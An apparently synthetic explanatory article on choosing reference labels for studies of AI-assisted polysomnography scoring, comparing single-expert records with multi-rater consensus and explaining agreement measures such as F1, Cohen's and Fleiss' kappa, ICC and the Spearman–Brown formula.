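# Building reference labels for AI-assisted clinical event scoring: expert consensus or a single expert's record

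## Event scoring, reference labels and the comparisons a study makes

Event scoring means going through a medical recording and marking where defined clinical events begin, or which category each stretch of the recording belongs to, according to a written manual. Sleep laboratories do it every day. A patient spends the night wearing sensors that record brain waves, eye movement, muscle tone, breathing, heart rhythm and blood oxygen. A technologist then reads through the whole recording, called a polysomnogram. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* (Choo, Mok and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this takes one to two hours. The scoring software in that study took about 43 seconds.

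Scoring software is fast, so researchers want to know whether seeing a model's marks helps clinicians score better or only faster. A study of that question needs reference labels, which are the marks treated as correct. In most event scoring, these labels are one expert's judgment or the merged judgments of several experts, so the common term "ground truth" is too strong.

### What a scorer does with one night

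Most laboratories use the scoring manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). According to AASM's *Getting started with Sleep ISR*, a help page for its online test of scorers, the standard screen has three channels of brain waves (electroencephalogram, or EEG), two of eye movement, one of chin muscle activity and one of the heart. The channels below these show signals from a snoring microphone, both legs, two airflow sensors, and belts around the chest and abdomen, along with the oxygen level, updated every second.

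The scorer stages sleep in 30-second epochs, so an eight-hour recording has 960 of them. Each epoch gets one of five labels: wake, N1, N2, N3 (from light to deep sleep) or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. If two stages share an epoch, the scorer picks the one that fills more of it. If an epoch is unreadable because the patient rolled over, the scorer labels it wake if it shows any trace of the waking rhythm or is next to an epoch of wake, according to *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice*. Otherwise, the scorer gives it the same label as the epoch that follows.

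Arousals are brief shifts in brain-wave activity that interrupt sleep. Under AASM's *Scoring Arousals (A)*, an arousal must last at least three seconds and follow at least ten seconds of continuous sleep. In REM sleep, the chin muscle must also tense for at least one second. Clinicians usually mark only the onset, because the duration has little clinical use.

To score breathing, the scorer switches to a longer view, typically two minutes. *Rules for Scoring Respiratory Events in Sleep* (Berry, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2012) defines an apnea in adults as a drop in airflow of at least 90% from the level before the event, lasting at least ten seconds. A hypopnea is a shallower drop of at least 30%, also lasting at least ten seconds, and it counts only if blood oxygen falls by at least 3% or an arousal accompanies it. A scorer who misses an arousal may therefore miss a hypopnea as well.

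Scoring leg movements also depends on earlier marks. AASM's *General Instructions* to test-takers require movements of 0.5 to 10 seconds, in a series of at least four, with 5 to 90 seconds between them. They exclude any movement during a breathing event or within half a second of one.

Neurologists also apply written descriptions to a trace when they read an EEG for epilepsy. They mark where seizures start and stop, and they mark spikes, the short sharp discharges that can occur between seizures.

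### Why no outside truth settles most marks

The AASM defines an arousal, and a person decides whether a stretch of signal fits the definition. When scorers disagree, no later test can show who was right, whereas a biopsy can often confirm or rule out a tumour that a radiologist suspects.

Event scoring is only partly measurement, even though its rules contain numbers. Software can read a 3% fall in oxygen saturation from the trace, but someone must still decide what the baseline was, or whether a shift in the EEG was abrupt.

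The thresholds are conventions. The task force that revised the breathing rules, Berry and colleagues, found the published evidence too limited for most of its recommendations, so it settled them by rounds of voting and redrafting. In Sleep Review, the physicians Tat-Kong Wong and Carole Marcus report that the original committee chose the three-second minimum for arousals on methodological rather than physiological grounds, because scorers could not agree on anything shorter. An arousal of 2.5 seconds is therefore not scored, even though it may matter to the sleeper.

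A set of labels is also correct only relative to a scoring rule and a date, because conventions change and two are sometimes in force at once. For years the manual has carried two definitions of hypopnea, one requiring a 3% fall in oxygen or an arousal and the other a 4% fall. AASM's *Polysomnography for obstructive sleep apnea should include arousal-based scoring* attributes differences in laboratory reports and in patients' treatment to the two definitions. AASM's *Summary of Updates in Version 3* (2023) made the 4% rule optional and added a rule for arousals just before the sleeper wakes, but AASM's *General Instructions* still have test-takers use 4%.

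Scorers' habits can also affect the labels. In *Automated Analysis of the AASM Inter-Scorer Reliability Gold Standard Polysomnogram Dataset*, Tripathi, Nasiri and colleagues (2025) asked three experienced technicians to use the AASM leg-movement rules. The technicians normally followed another group's guidelines, which retain movements tied to breathing events, and the researchers conceded that some of this habit would carry over.

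Choo and colleagues attribute most disagreement over sleep stages to epochs that are inherently ambiguous, and less to inattention and bias. If they are right, more careful scoring would not eliminate the disagreement.

### Two kinds of reference

Given all this, a study can take its correct answers from one person or from several.

In a single-expert reference, one person has scored each recording, often as part of routine care. These labels are appealing because thousands of them already exist, and Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-scored sleep databases*, note that researchers have trained almost all automated stagers on them. The expert can differ from one recording to the next. In the hospital that Choo and colleagues studied, one of five technologists scored each record, and the paper calls the five together "expert 1".

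For a consensus reference, several raters score the same recording and the researchers merge the results. Fiorillo and colleagues used three public databases in which five or six clinicians had scored every night, and gave each epoch the stage that most of them had chosen. The AASM had 11 experienced scorers score more than 100 records to certify scoring software against their labels. Merging is fairly simple for stages because every rater labels the same epochs. Arousals are harder to merge because raters mark them at slightly different times, and someone has to decide which marks belong to the same event.

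### The three-way comparison

Studies of AI assistance usually compare the person alone, the AI alone and the person with AI, each against the same reference labels. The most relevant example here is *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), in which eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals in recordings from a German clinic. A model proposed regions where an arousal probably began, and the scorer could accept a proposal, shift it, ignore it or add their own mark. The scorer's own marks and the accepted proposals together made up the score for the person with AI.

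Participants scored two of the four main recordings unaided, then saw the model's proposals as a quality check. This gave the researchers an unaided and an assisted score from the same person for the same night, with the model's unedited output as the third arm. On the other two recordings, participants saw the proposals from the start.

Kraft and colleagues use a benefit ratio to measure how much of the available improvement a person gained by working with the AI. It is the team's score minus the person's unaided score, divided by the AI's score minus the person's unaided score. If the person alone scores 0.60, the AI 0.80 and the team 0.75, the ratio is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75. A ratio above 1 means the team outscored the AI, and a ratio below 0 means the person did worse with the AI than alone. The ratio makes sense only where the AI outscores the unaided person, and all three scores change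 if the reference labels change.

Kraft and colleagues ran their main tests against the clinic's own labels, which had also been used to train the model. As a check, they repeated the whole comparison against a consensus of the participants.

Choo and colleagues had two experts score each night independently and did not treat any scoring as the correct one. They asked whether the software agreed with either expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

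### Counting matches: precision, recall and F1

Suppose the reference for one night has 100 arousals. A scorer marks 80, and 60 of those fall close enough in time to a reference arousal to count as the same event. These 60 are true positives. The other 20 marks match nothing in the reference, so they are false positives. The 40 reference arousals that the scorer missed are false negatives.

Precision is the share of the marks that are correct, 60 / 80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the reference events that the scorer found, 60 / 100 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

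F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a scorer can't get a high F1 by marking everything, which gives perfect recall but low precision, or by marking only a few obvious events. F1 also equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of marks on both sides, here 120 / 180, so it stays the same if the scorer and the reference trade places. This makes it useful for comparing two scorers without treating either as correct, but it also means that F1 doesn't show whether a scorer marks too many events or too few. On one recording in the study by Kraft and colleagues, the model found 198 of 209 reference arousals and marked 133 others. A clinician would want to know that this model overcalls, which its recall of 0.95 and precision of 0.60 show but its F1 of 0.73 does not.

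Doctors reading a sleep report mostly use rates, such as arousals per hour of sleep, and a rate depends only on how many events are counted, not on whether each one matches the reference. The scorer above undercounts by 20%. Another scorer who marked exactly 100 arousals, 60 of them matching, would have the correct count but a lower F1 of 0.60. Kraft and colleagues therefore report results for both event matching and rates.

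### Agreement beyond chance: the kappas and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of epochs to which two scorers give the same label. When events are rare, it can be high even for a scorer who misses all of them. Tripathi and colleagues compared the scoring system CAISR with a panel of five experts on 11,400 epochs. The panel had marked limb movements in 422 of them. CAISR agreed with the panel on 94.89% of the epochs, while a scorer who marked no limb movements would have agreed on 96.3%.

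Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement between two raters, and p_e the agreement to expect if each had handed out labels at random in their own usual proportions, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A scorer who marks nothing gets 0, and CAISR got 0.11. CAISR's two figures imply that it and the panel both marked a movement in only about 45 epochs, out of the panel's 422 and roughly 250 of CAISR's own. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, but such bands are of little use when one label dominates. Choo and colleagues found a few nights with high agreement but very low kappa, and one or two sleep stages filled nearly all of each of those nights.

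Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa applies the same formula to larger groups, as long as every epoch has the same number of ratings. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over epochs, and chance agreement is calculated from how often the whole group uses each label. If five scorers label an epoch wake, wake, wake, N1 and N2, three of the ten possible pairs agree, so that epoch contributes 0.3 to the average.

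Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some scorings are missing, as in one of the databases that Fiorillo and colleagues used, where some epochs lack a scoring from one or more of the six clinicians. Researchers can also choose how much weight to give each kind of disagreement, so that confusing N2 with N3 counts less than confusing wake with N3.

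### Why epochs and events give different numbers

The worked example can also be put on an epoch grid. If each arousal falls in its own epoch and matching marks land in the same epoch, then of the night's 960 epochs, 60 have an arousal in both scorings, 60 in only one, and 840 in neither. In a second version of the example, all the arousals fall within three hours and only those hours are scored.

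| | Whole night, 960 epochs | Three busy hours, 360 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs empty in both scorings | 840 | 240 |
| Percent agreement | 93.8% | 83.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The scorer's work is the same in both columns, but five quiet hours add ten points of agreement and also raise kappa, because each empty epoch counts as agreement. F1 is unchanged because it does not count stretches that both sides correctly left unmarked. The number of those stretches depends on how the night is divided, and dividing it into seconds instead of epochs gives far more of them.

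The epoch grid also distorts individual events. If one scorer puts an arousal at second 29 and another at second 31, they match in an event-level comparison, but an epoch-level comparison produces two disagreements, one in each epoch. When researchers record only whether an epoch contains an arousal, as Tripathi and colleagues did, two arousals in one epoch become a single "yes", so missing one of them doesn't lower a scorer's agreement. In the AASM's test, an apnea that crosses a boundary counts in both epochs. Tripathi and colleagues recommend that later evaluations add precision, recall and F1 for event-driven tasks.

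Sleep centres already compare scorers at different levels of detail. AASM's *Inter-scorer Reliability (ISR) Fact Sheet* requires reliability checks to compare sleep staging epoch by epoch, but breathing events only by total number and by type, which does not show whether two scorers marked the same breaths. Researchers increasingly report several levels side by side. AJMC's *Deep Learning Model Matches Expert Agreement in Sleep Arousal Scoring* (2026) describes an arousal model whose developers compared it with ten scorers on F1, second-by-second kappa and agreement in arousals per hour. The model beat the median agreement between scorers on all three.

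## Deciding whether one expert's record is enough

One expert's scoring of a night contains several kinds of error. Adding scorers reduces some, adding patients reduces others, and one kind remains whatever the study does. Whether a single expert's record can serve as the reference depends on which of these errors would distort the answer to the study's question.

### Four parts of a scorer's marks

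Take the number of arousals that a scorer marks in one night. It is the sum of four parts:

marked arousals = rulebook arousals + shared error + individual bias + random slips

Rulebook arousals are the events that fit the written definition. Shared error is what all scorers get wrong, perhaps because faint arousals are hard to see on the standard screen. Individual bias is one scorer's stable tendency to mark more, fewer or different events than colleagues. Random slips are mistakes that a scorer would not repeat if they scored the same night again, such as missing an event at the end of a long shift.

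Suppose a night's recording has 100 arousals by the rulebook, and every scorer overlooks the same 10 faint ones. A generous scorer adds 25 borderline shifts, misses another 5 arousals through inattention, and counts 110. A strict scorer leaves out another 20, marks 2 artefacts by accident, and counts 72. Their average is 91. With more scorers, the average would settle near 90 rather than 100, because generous and strict habits offset each other, as do slips, but everyone still overlooks the same 10 arousals.

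If the scorers' habits are independent, the typical size of the remaining bias and slips is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scorers, so four scorers leave half as much as one. Scorers who trained together tend to be biased in the same direction, and adding more of them does not reduce that shared error.

The rulebook count is idealised, because the manual does not settle every case. In a scoring project described in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model* (Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues, 2024), ten experts could flag a sleep stage as uncertain, and at least one of them did so in 10% of epochs.

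Comparing a scorer with their own earlier work measures random slips, while comparing two scorers measures those slips and individual bias together. Neither comparison reveals errors that scorers share, so the agreement figures below do not reflect them.

### Twelve experts and one patient

Twelve experts independently scored an overnight laboratory sleep recording of a 76-year-old man with sleep apnea. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep for polysomnography* (Anderer, Ross and colleagues, 2023) lists what each expert found. Time in N1, the lightest stage, ranged from 23.5 to 134 minutes. Time in N3, the deepest, ranged from 0 to 67 minutes, and three experts found none. Total sleep differed by an hour. Any two scorers might look fairly consistent. The first two listed agreed on 75.6% of epochs, but all twelve agreed on only 36.9%, and none of those epochs were N1 or N3.

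A single night cannot show whether these gaps come from scorers' habits or occasional mistakes. The same twelve experts had scored ten nights, so Anderer and colleagues could test whether one scorer in a pair consistently found more of a stage than the other. Among the 66 possible pairs, chance alone would produce about one differing pair per stage at a significance level of 0.01. They found 25 for N1, 28 for N2 and 27 for N3, and only five pairs showed no difference on any of the measures tested. Much of the spread between scorers is therefore individual bias.

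Anderer and colleagues conclude that it is "highly questionable to rely on a single expert's assessment". Most of them work for Philips, which sells scoring software, but other groups have found equally large differences between scorers. In *Reliability of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine Rules*, Younes, Kuna and colleagues (2018) gave recordings of 70 women to ten highly trained technologists, two from each of five centres. According to Anderer and colleagues, time in N1 sleep ranged from 16 to 155 minutes on average. For almost every woman, the choice of technologist could put N1 well below or well above normal.

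### Ten scorers from seven centres

The fullest measurements come from the Sleep Revolution project, in which ten experts from seven centres in Europe and Australia each scored the same 50 polysomnograms. *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023) reports an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for sleep stages, with all ten scorers agreeing on 48% of epochs. The scorer who marked the most N1 sleep marked three times as much as the one who marked the least. Most slips average out over 50 nights, so the gaps between the scorers' totals come mainly from habit.

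Henna Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers*, used the same 50 nights to test the arousal model that AJMC described. Each of the ten experts had marked between 2,737 and 8,679 arousals. Grouping marks that coincided in time gave 15,304 places where at least one expert saw an arousal. Five or more experts agreed on only a third of these, and nearly two in five were marked by just one expert. The median second-by-second kappa between pairs of scorers was 0.46.

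| Ten scorers, 50 nights | Lowest scorer | Highest scorer | Kappa among scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake, minutes per night | 39 | 76 | 0.76 |
| N1, minutes per night | 20 | 60 | 0.41 |
| N2, minutes per night | 164 | 232 | 0.67 |
| N3, minutes per night | 53 | 127 | 0.74 |
| REM, minutes per night | 78 | 98 | 0.86 |
| Arousals per night | 55 | 174 | 0.46 |

For rates such as arousals per hour, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

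ICC = patient variance / (patient variance + scorer variance + residual variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from differences between patients. Individual scorers' biases count toward the scorer variance, and slips count toward the residual variance. An ICC of 1 means that all scorers give each patient the same value. For arousals per hour, the median ICC between pairs of the ten scorers was 0.59, so about two-fifths of the variation for a typical pair came from the scoring.

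Agreement on breathing events is much higher by this measure. Doctors grade sleep apnea by the apnea–hypopnea index, the number of apneas and hypopneas per hour of sleep. In *Temporal and sleep stage-dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* (Minna Pitkänen, Henna Pitkänen and colleagues, 2024), the index had an ICC of 0.93 among the ten scorers. Second by second, however, Fleiss' kappa was 0.32. The researchers grouped events that scorers had marked at around the same time, and in the median group only three of the ten had marked anything. Scorers can agree on the index while disagreeing on individual events, partly because patients range from hardly any events to dozens per hour, and differences between scorers are small by comparison.

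Scorers can have an ICC of 0.93 and still disagree on the diagnosis. The index has cut-offs at 5, 15 and 30 events per hour for mild, moderate and severe apnea, and all ten scorers agreed on the class for only 34% of participants. The share of participants classed as having no apnea ranged from 26% to 52%, depending on the scorer. Of all the index values, 22% were within one event per hour of a cut-off.

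These figures may overstate how closely the scorers agree. Rusanen and colleagues explain that each of the ten ran the software's automatic analysis and then corrected it, to match common clinical practice. Ten people correcting the same draft are likely to agree more than ten people scoring from scratch.

### How much training helps

Some experts agree much more closely. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, Choi, Ha and colleagues (2026) had three scorers, each with at least ten years of experience, review the manual together before independently scoring 30 patients. Fleiss' kappa was 0.93 for sleep stages and 0.87 for arousals. In patients with severe apnea, whose sleep is more broken up, the values fell to 0.86 and 0.82.

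Neither figure is directly comparable with the 0.71 and 0.46 above, because kappa depends on the number of scorers and on the number and length of the recordings. For arousals, Choi and colleagues also compared 30-second epochs rather than single seconds. Joint training may still explain part of the difference, because it makes scorers' habits more alike. Any one of the three is then a better stand-in for the other two, but their agreement does not show that their shared habits follow the manual.

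Most published figures lie between these extremes. The review *Polysomnography in Transition* cites a 2022 meta-analysis of 11 studies that put kappa between two scorers at 0.76 for sleep staging overall and 0.24 for N1. In *Feasibility and acceptance of self-applied home type-II PSG studies*, two certified scorers read the same 41 nights, and one scored an average of 17 minutes of N1 per night while the other scored 34. Their ICC was 0.32 for N1 and 0.62 for arousals per hour, compared with 0.97 for the apnea–hypopnea index. The ranking hardly changes from study to study, with scorers agreeing well on rates of breathing events and total sleep time, poorly on arousals, and least on N1.

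### The same scorer, some months later

The usual test for random slips is to have a scorer rescore an old recording and compare the two results. In a large American cohort study with supervised scorers, kappa for sleep stages exceeded 0.80 on this test, which is good agreement by the usual standards. But with the mix of stages in an ordinary night, a kappa of 0.80 means that about one epoch in seven got a different label the second time.

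Scorers' habits can also drift over time. Berthomier, Muto and colleagues (2019), in *Looking for a reference for large datasets*, measured this with an algorithm that always gives the same output for the same recording. Six experts from one laboratory trained together until each agreed with the lead expert on 80% of epochs. All six then scored the same four nights. Starting about six weeks later, they scored another 88 nights over six months, with one expert per night. Their kappa against the algorithm fell from 0.75 to 0.70, with a drop for every expert.

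Berthomier and colleagues attribute the fall to a change in the experts, since the algorithm cannot change. But the nights also differed. The first four came from two volunteers and the other 88 from 22, some of whom were recovering from 40 hours without sleep, so the later recordings may have been harder to score. The fall does fit the researchers' warning that the benefit of a training session wears off and that laboratories have to repeat it. In a clinical archive that spans many years, the first and last records may follow slightly different scoring habits even when the same person scored them.

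### Colleagues and other centres

Scorers from the same centre agree with each other on sleep stages more than scorers from different centres do. Among the ten Sleep Revolution scorers, the three pairs from the same centre had the three highest kappas (0.79, 0.85 and 0.78), and the lowest, 0.58, was between two scorers from different centres. Comparisons across many laboratories also tend to give lower kappas. Choo and colleagues cite 0.68 among scorers from eight European laboratories and 0.63 across an international group of nine centres, whereas the six jointly trained experts in Berthomier and colleagues' study reached 0.81. Some of that gap arises because those six scored healthy young men.

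The pattern is weaker for breathing events. Minna Pitkänen and colleagues found that pairs from the same centre did not always agree best. They doubt that local conventions explain the disagreement, though three pairs are too few to settle the question.

One expert's record can reflect their clinic's scoring habits as well as their own. Adding a second scorer from the same clinic would reduce the effect of individual habits but not of the shared ones.

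### Many scorers, one per recording

Datasets are often described with a phrase like "scored by five experts". This can mean that all five scored every night, which allows a consensus, or that they divided the nights among themselves, which gives each night a single-expert reference.

Suppose five scorers each take 200 of 1,000 nights. The average amount of N1 over the whole dataset then contains the average of the five scorers' biases, which is probably smaller than any one scorer's bias, but each patient's label still contains one scorer's full bias. If the most and least generous of the ten Sleep Revolution scorers had shared the work, a patient's N1 time could have differed by 40 minutes depending on which of them scored the recording. In this respect the divided dataset is worse than one scored entirely by the same person, because a single scorer's bias is the same for every patient,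 while differences between scorers look like differences between patients.

Some researchers test whether scorers are interchangeable before pooling them. In *Validation of an Automatic Arousal Detection Algorithm for Whole-Night Sleep EEG Recordings*, four raters in Basel divided the recordings among themselves, and a fifth scored all of them for arousals. The four raters' kappas against the fifth did not differ significantly (p = 0.47), so the study treated the four as one scorer. This test is useful, but two raters can have the same kappa against a third even though one marks too many arousals and the other too few. Comparing how many arousals each rater marked per hour would have been a better check for that.

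The 205 test nights in Henna Pitkänen and colleagues' study come from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), an American cohort. Each night had been read by only one of three scorers, and the model reached an F1 of 0.77. On the Sleep Revolution nights, the researchers compared the same model output with the records of ten experts, and F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.73 depending on the expert. A study with only one of those records could therefore have rated the model as poor or good, depending on whose record it used.

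### The case for the single record

Single-expert records cover far more nights than a panel can score. MESA supplied more than 2,000 scored nights, while the ten Sleep Revolution experts scored 50. Choo and colleagues estimate that scoring a night takes one to two hours, so having five people each score 1,000 nights would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours in total, or roughly three to six working years. A study can use a clinic's own records with almost no extra work, because someone has already scored them to treat the patients.

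Sample size matters most for uncommon groups of patients. Of the 50 Sleep Revolution participants, between three and seven had severe apnea, depending on the scorer. Researchers could not learn much about severe apnea from so few people, however well a panel had scored them.

The single record is also the scoring used in patients' care. Doctors decide on treatment from the report of the technologist on duty, so researchers studying what AI would change in a clinic need to know how that clinic scores now. A hospital that buys software to take over its scoring may want it to follow the hospital's conventions, including choices that the manual leaves open, such as which definition of hypopnea to use. A comparison with a panel from elsewhere would then mark the software down for scoring the way the hospital's doctors expect. However, a good result against a single record shows only that the software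 scores like that clinic, not that it scores correctly.

For some measures, a second scorer adds very little. *Methods for home-based self-applied polysomnography* describes a cohort study of about 850 nights, 45 of which a second technician rescored. The ICC was above 0.98 for the apnea–hypopnea index and 0.96 for total sleep time, but 0.89 for arousals per hour and 0.68 for arousals in REM sleep. Rescoring about one night in twenty showed which measures could be trusted from one scorer.

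Such a check needs enough recordings to give a precise estimate. *4 reliability chat*, the reliability page of a children's sleep dataset, covers ten recordings that two scorers both rescored. Each scorer had originally scored five of them, so the design measures both agreement between the scorers and each scorer's consistency over time. But ten recordings are too few. The ICC for the share of deep sleep was 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.93, which spans poor to excellent reliability.

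### When one record suffices

One record per night is usually enough when the study's outcome is an average over many patients and the same scorers read all the groups being compared. Averaging over 400 nights reduces random errors to a twentieth of their single-night size. It does not reduce a scorer's bias, but if that bias adds about the same amount to every patient, it cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Berthomier and colleagues gave all four nights of each volunteer to the same expert to get this benefit. A proportional bias cancels only partly. A scorer who marks 30% too many arousals will also overstate the difference between groups by 30%, though the direction of the difference will be right.

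One expert's record is also enough for measures on which experts hardly differ, mainly the apnea–hypopnea index and total sleep time, as long as no one's diagnosis depends on the exact value. If a study sorts patients into severity classes, a second scorer could score only the patients near a cut-off. That would have been about one in five patients in the Sleep Revolution data.

A single expert's record is also reasonable for a first comparison of candidate tools. A model that does badly against several clinics' archives is probably a bad model, and no one needs a panel to discard it. Small differences between the remaining models are much less informative. When F1 can change by 0.40 with the choice of expert, a lead of 0.03 may reflect only which expert's habits the model has learned.

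One expert's record is not enough for a study of individual arousals or N1, particularly if the study has few recordings, because that expert's habits make up a large part of the reference. It is also not enough when different experts scored the groups being compared. For example, if one hospital supplied the patients with AI-assisted scoring and another supplied the patients without it, any difference between the hospitals' scoring styles would look like an effect of the AI.

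One expert's record is also a poor basis for showing that assistance makes people more accurate. Suppose an expert marks all 100 rulebook arousals and 30 others that do not qualify. A participant who marks exactly the 100 gets an F1 of 2 × 100 / (100 + 130) = 0.87, while a participant who shares the expert's habit can reach 1. If the AI learned to score from that expert's records, as the model in Kraft and colleagues' arousal study learned from its clinic, accepting its extra proposals will raise participants' scores even though their marks follow the rulebook less closely.

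## Choosing raters and keeping them independent

When a study needs several raters per night, their biases and slips offset each other only to the extent that their errors are independent. This determines how many raters are worth paying for, who they should be, and what they may look at while they score.

### What a third and a fifth rater add

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether an epoch contains an arousal, and suppose each rater answers correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is correct when all three are right or exactly two are:

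0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So three raters get it right about 90% of the time, and the same sum for five raters gives 94%.

Now suppose that all raters are wrong on the same 10% of cases, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken convention. For each rater's overall accuracy to stay at 80%, each must be right on 0.8 / 0.9 = 89% of the other cases. A majority of five is then right on 98.8% of those cases, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.988 = 89%. Adding more raters cannot raise this above 90%.

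| Raters voting | Independent errors | Shared error on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

In this example, a panel of three raters with independent errors is as accurate as a panel of seven who share an error on a tenth of cases. Agreement within the panel doesn't reveal the problem, because the shared error makes raters agree more often without making any of them more accurate. Two raters who share the error give the same answer 82% of the time, compared with 68% for two with independent errors.

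Voting also lowers the detection rate for events that most raters miss. If each of five raters catches a certain kind of faint arousal 40% of the time, a majority catches it only 32% of the time.

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, measured how much majority voting improved agreement on real images. Two panels labelled about 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, with three radiologists per panel reading each image independently. For an enlarged heart, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 between single readers and 0.66 between the two panels' majority votes. For fluid in the lungs, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.30, mainly because radiologists differed over how much fluid was enough to count. Two competent panels of three can therefore produce quite different reference labels from the same images.

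Three raters are a reasonable minimum, and five are better. In the table, going from five to seven adds at most 2.5 points and takes another two to four hours of scoring per night. The money for those extra hours is usually better spent on raters from another laboratory.

### Averaged counts and the Spearman–Brown formula

For a rate such as arousals per hour, researchers can average the raters' values instead of taking a vote. Averaging k raters divides the scorer and residual variance in the intraclass correlation (ICC) by k and leaves the patient variance alone, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

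ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2022), in *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times*, had 12 technicians at a Dutch sleep centre score the same five recordings for arousals. The ICC for one technician's arousals per hour was 0.68. For an average of five technicians, the formula gives

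5 × 0.68 / (1 + 4 × 0.68) = 3.40 / 3.72 = 0.91

Three technicians would reach 0.86, so a study would need five to reach 0.90. But the starting value comes from only five recordings, and its confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.95. If the true value were 0.39, the study would need 15 technicians to reach 0.90. A pilot meant to set the panel size should include more patients.

The formula approaches 1 as k grows, but it doesn't account for errors the raters share. It predicts only how closely a second panel from the same pool would reproduce the average, and the whole pool may still be counting too few arousals.

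### Raters from different laboratories

People who work in the same laboratory share teachers, software and habits. *CAISR* (Nasiri, Ganglberger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the scoring system of that name, gives an example. Three technicians from one Boston laboratory independently scored 98 nights, and their agreement with each other on leg movements was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Three members of the research team then reviewed the same nights exhaustively, in several rounds, to make a more careful set of labels. The technicians' median agreement with those labels was 0.41, and CAISR's was 0.89. CAISR's agreement with the technicians was only 0.40 to 0.52.

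The researchers conclude that high agreement between experts may reflect shared bias. Their own labels may also be biased, because the people who made them also built the software and may interpret the rules the way it applies them. But the technicians and the researchers cannot both be right about these leg movements, and the technicians' agreement with each other, at 0.87, did not reveal the problem. There was no similar gap on arousals, where the technicians' agreement with the careful labels was 0.76 to 0.79 and CAISR's was 0.78.

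Raters can also make the same errors because of their software or scoring habits. Nasiri and colleagues found that some arousals in their training data had standard lengths and misplaced boundaries, which they traced to keyboard shortcuts in scoring programs. In some datasets, scorers had marked an arousal with as few as 45% of apneas, and the researchers thought this was because scorers habitually left out arousals that accompany an apnea.

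A panel of three raters from three centres is therefore usually a better choice than a panel of five from one. It will probably have a lower kappa, since scorers from different centres agree less on sleep stages, and researchers should accept that. Even these raters share the manual and its standard display, so their errors are never fully independent. Training them together until they agree would bring back much of the shared error that the mixed panel was meant to avoid. It is safer to settle open choices in writing, such as which leg-movement rule applies, and then let the raters work alone.

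### Participants who also supply the reference

Qualified scorers are hard to recruit, so researchers sometimes use a study's participants as both test subjects and raters. Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2025), in *World of ScoreCraft*, did this with 16 sleep technologists. Each scored the same hour of sleep four times, twice from a standard recording and twice from a simpler device that patients can put on at home. The technologists saw suggested sleep stages in only one of the two sessions for each device. All the suggestions came from one human scorer, but half were labeled as AI, and the researchers deliberately made a fifth of them wrong. The reference was the majority vote of the participants' unaided scorings of the standard recording.

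Far more of the suggestions counted as wrong than planned, about 32% on the standard recording and 42% on the home device. Some of these errors were deliberate, but the scorer behind the suggestions also agreed with the participants' majority on only 76% of epochs. The study examined how participants respond to correct and incorrect suggestions, and those same participants' votes decided which suggestions were correct. If most of them made the same mistake, a suggestion that fixed it would count as an error, and anyone who accepted it would lose points.

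Using the same people as reference raters and experiment participants causes other problems. Each participant's vote pulls the reference towards their own scoring, and if only unaided votes count, the reference favours their unaided scoring over their assisted scoring. If assisted votes count, the AI's output enters the reference. Participants who rated the test recordings have also seen them before the experiment. Holm and colleagues put a week between the two pairs of sessions. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman left at least four months, during which each technician scored about 70 other recordings, and did not tell the technicians that they would see the same nights again.

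Past use of the AI may also affect raters' judgment. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments with a fictitious system for diagnosing tissue images that made a consistent error. In one experiment, people who had worked with the system repeated its error when they later worked alone. Raters should therefore take no other part in the study and, if possible, have never used the tool under test.

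### What raters may see

Raters should score without seeing the AI's output, the original clinical labels or one another's marks. They should all have the same signals, display and version of the rulebook.

Hiding the original arousal labels does not make raters fully independent if they can still see the original sleep stages. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman removed patients' identities and earlier marks, but gave all 12 technicians the clinic's sleep stages as context for scoring arousals, breathing events and leg movements. This suited their purpose because it kept disagreement over staging out of the comparison. In a reference, it would carry one scorer's staging errors into every rater's work. An arousal counts only after ten seconds of sleep, so if the clinic had wrongly labelled a stretch as wake, all 12 would have had reason to leave out an arousal there. For a reference, each rater should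 score the sleep stages independently, or the panel should settle them before anyone marks arousals.

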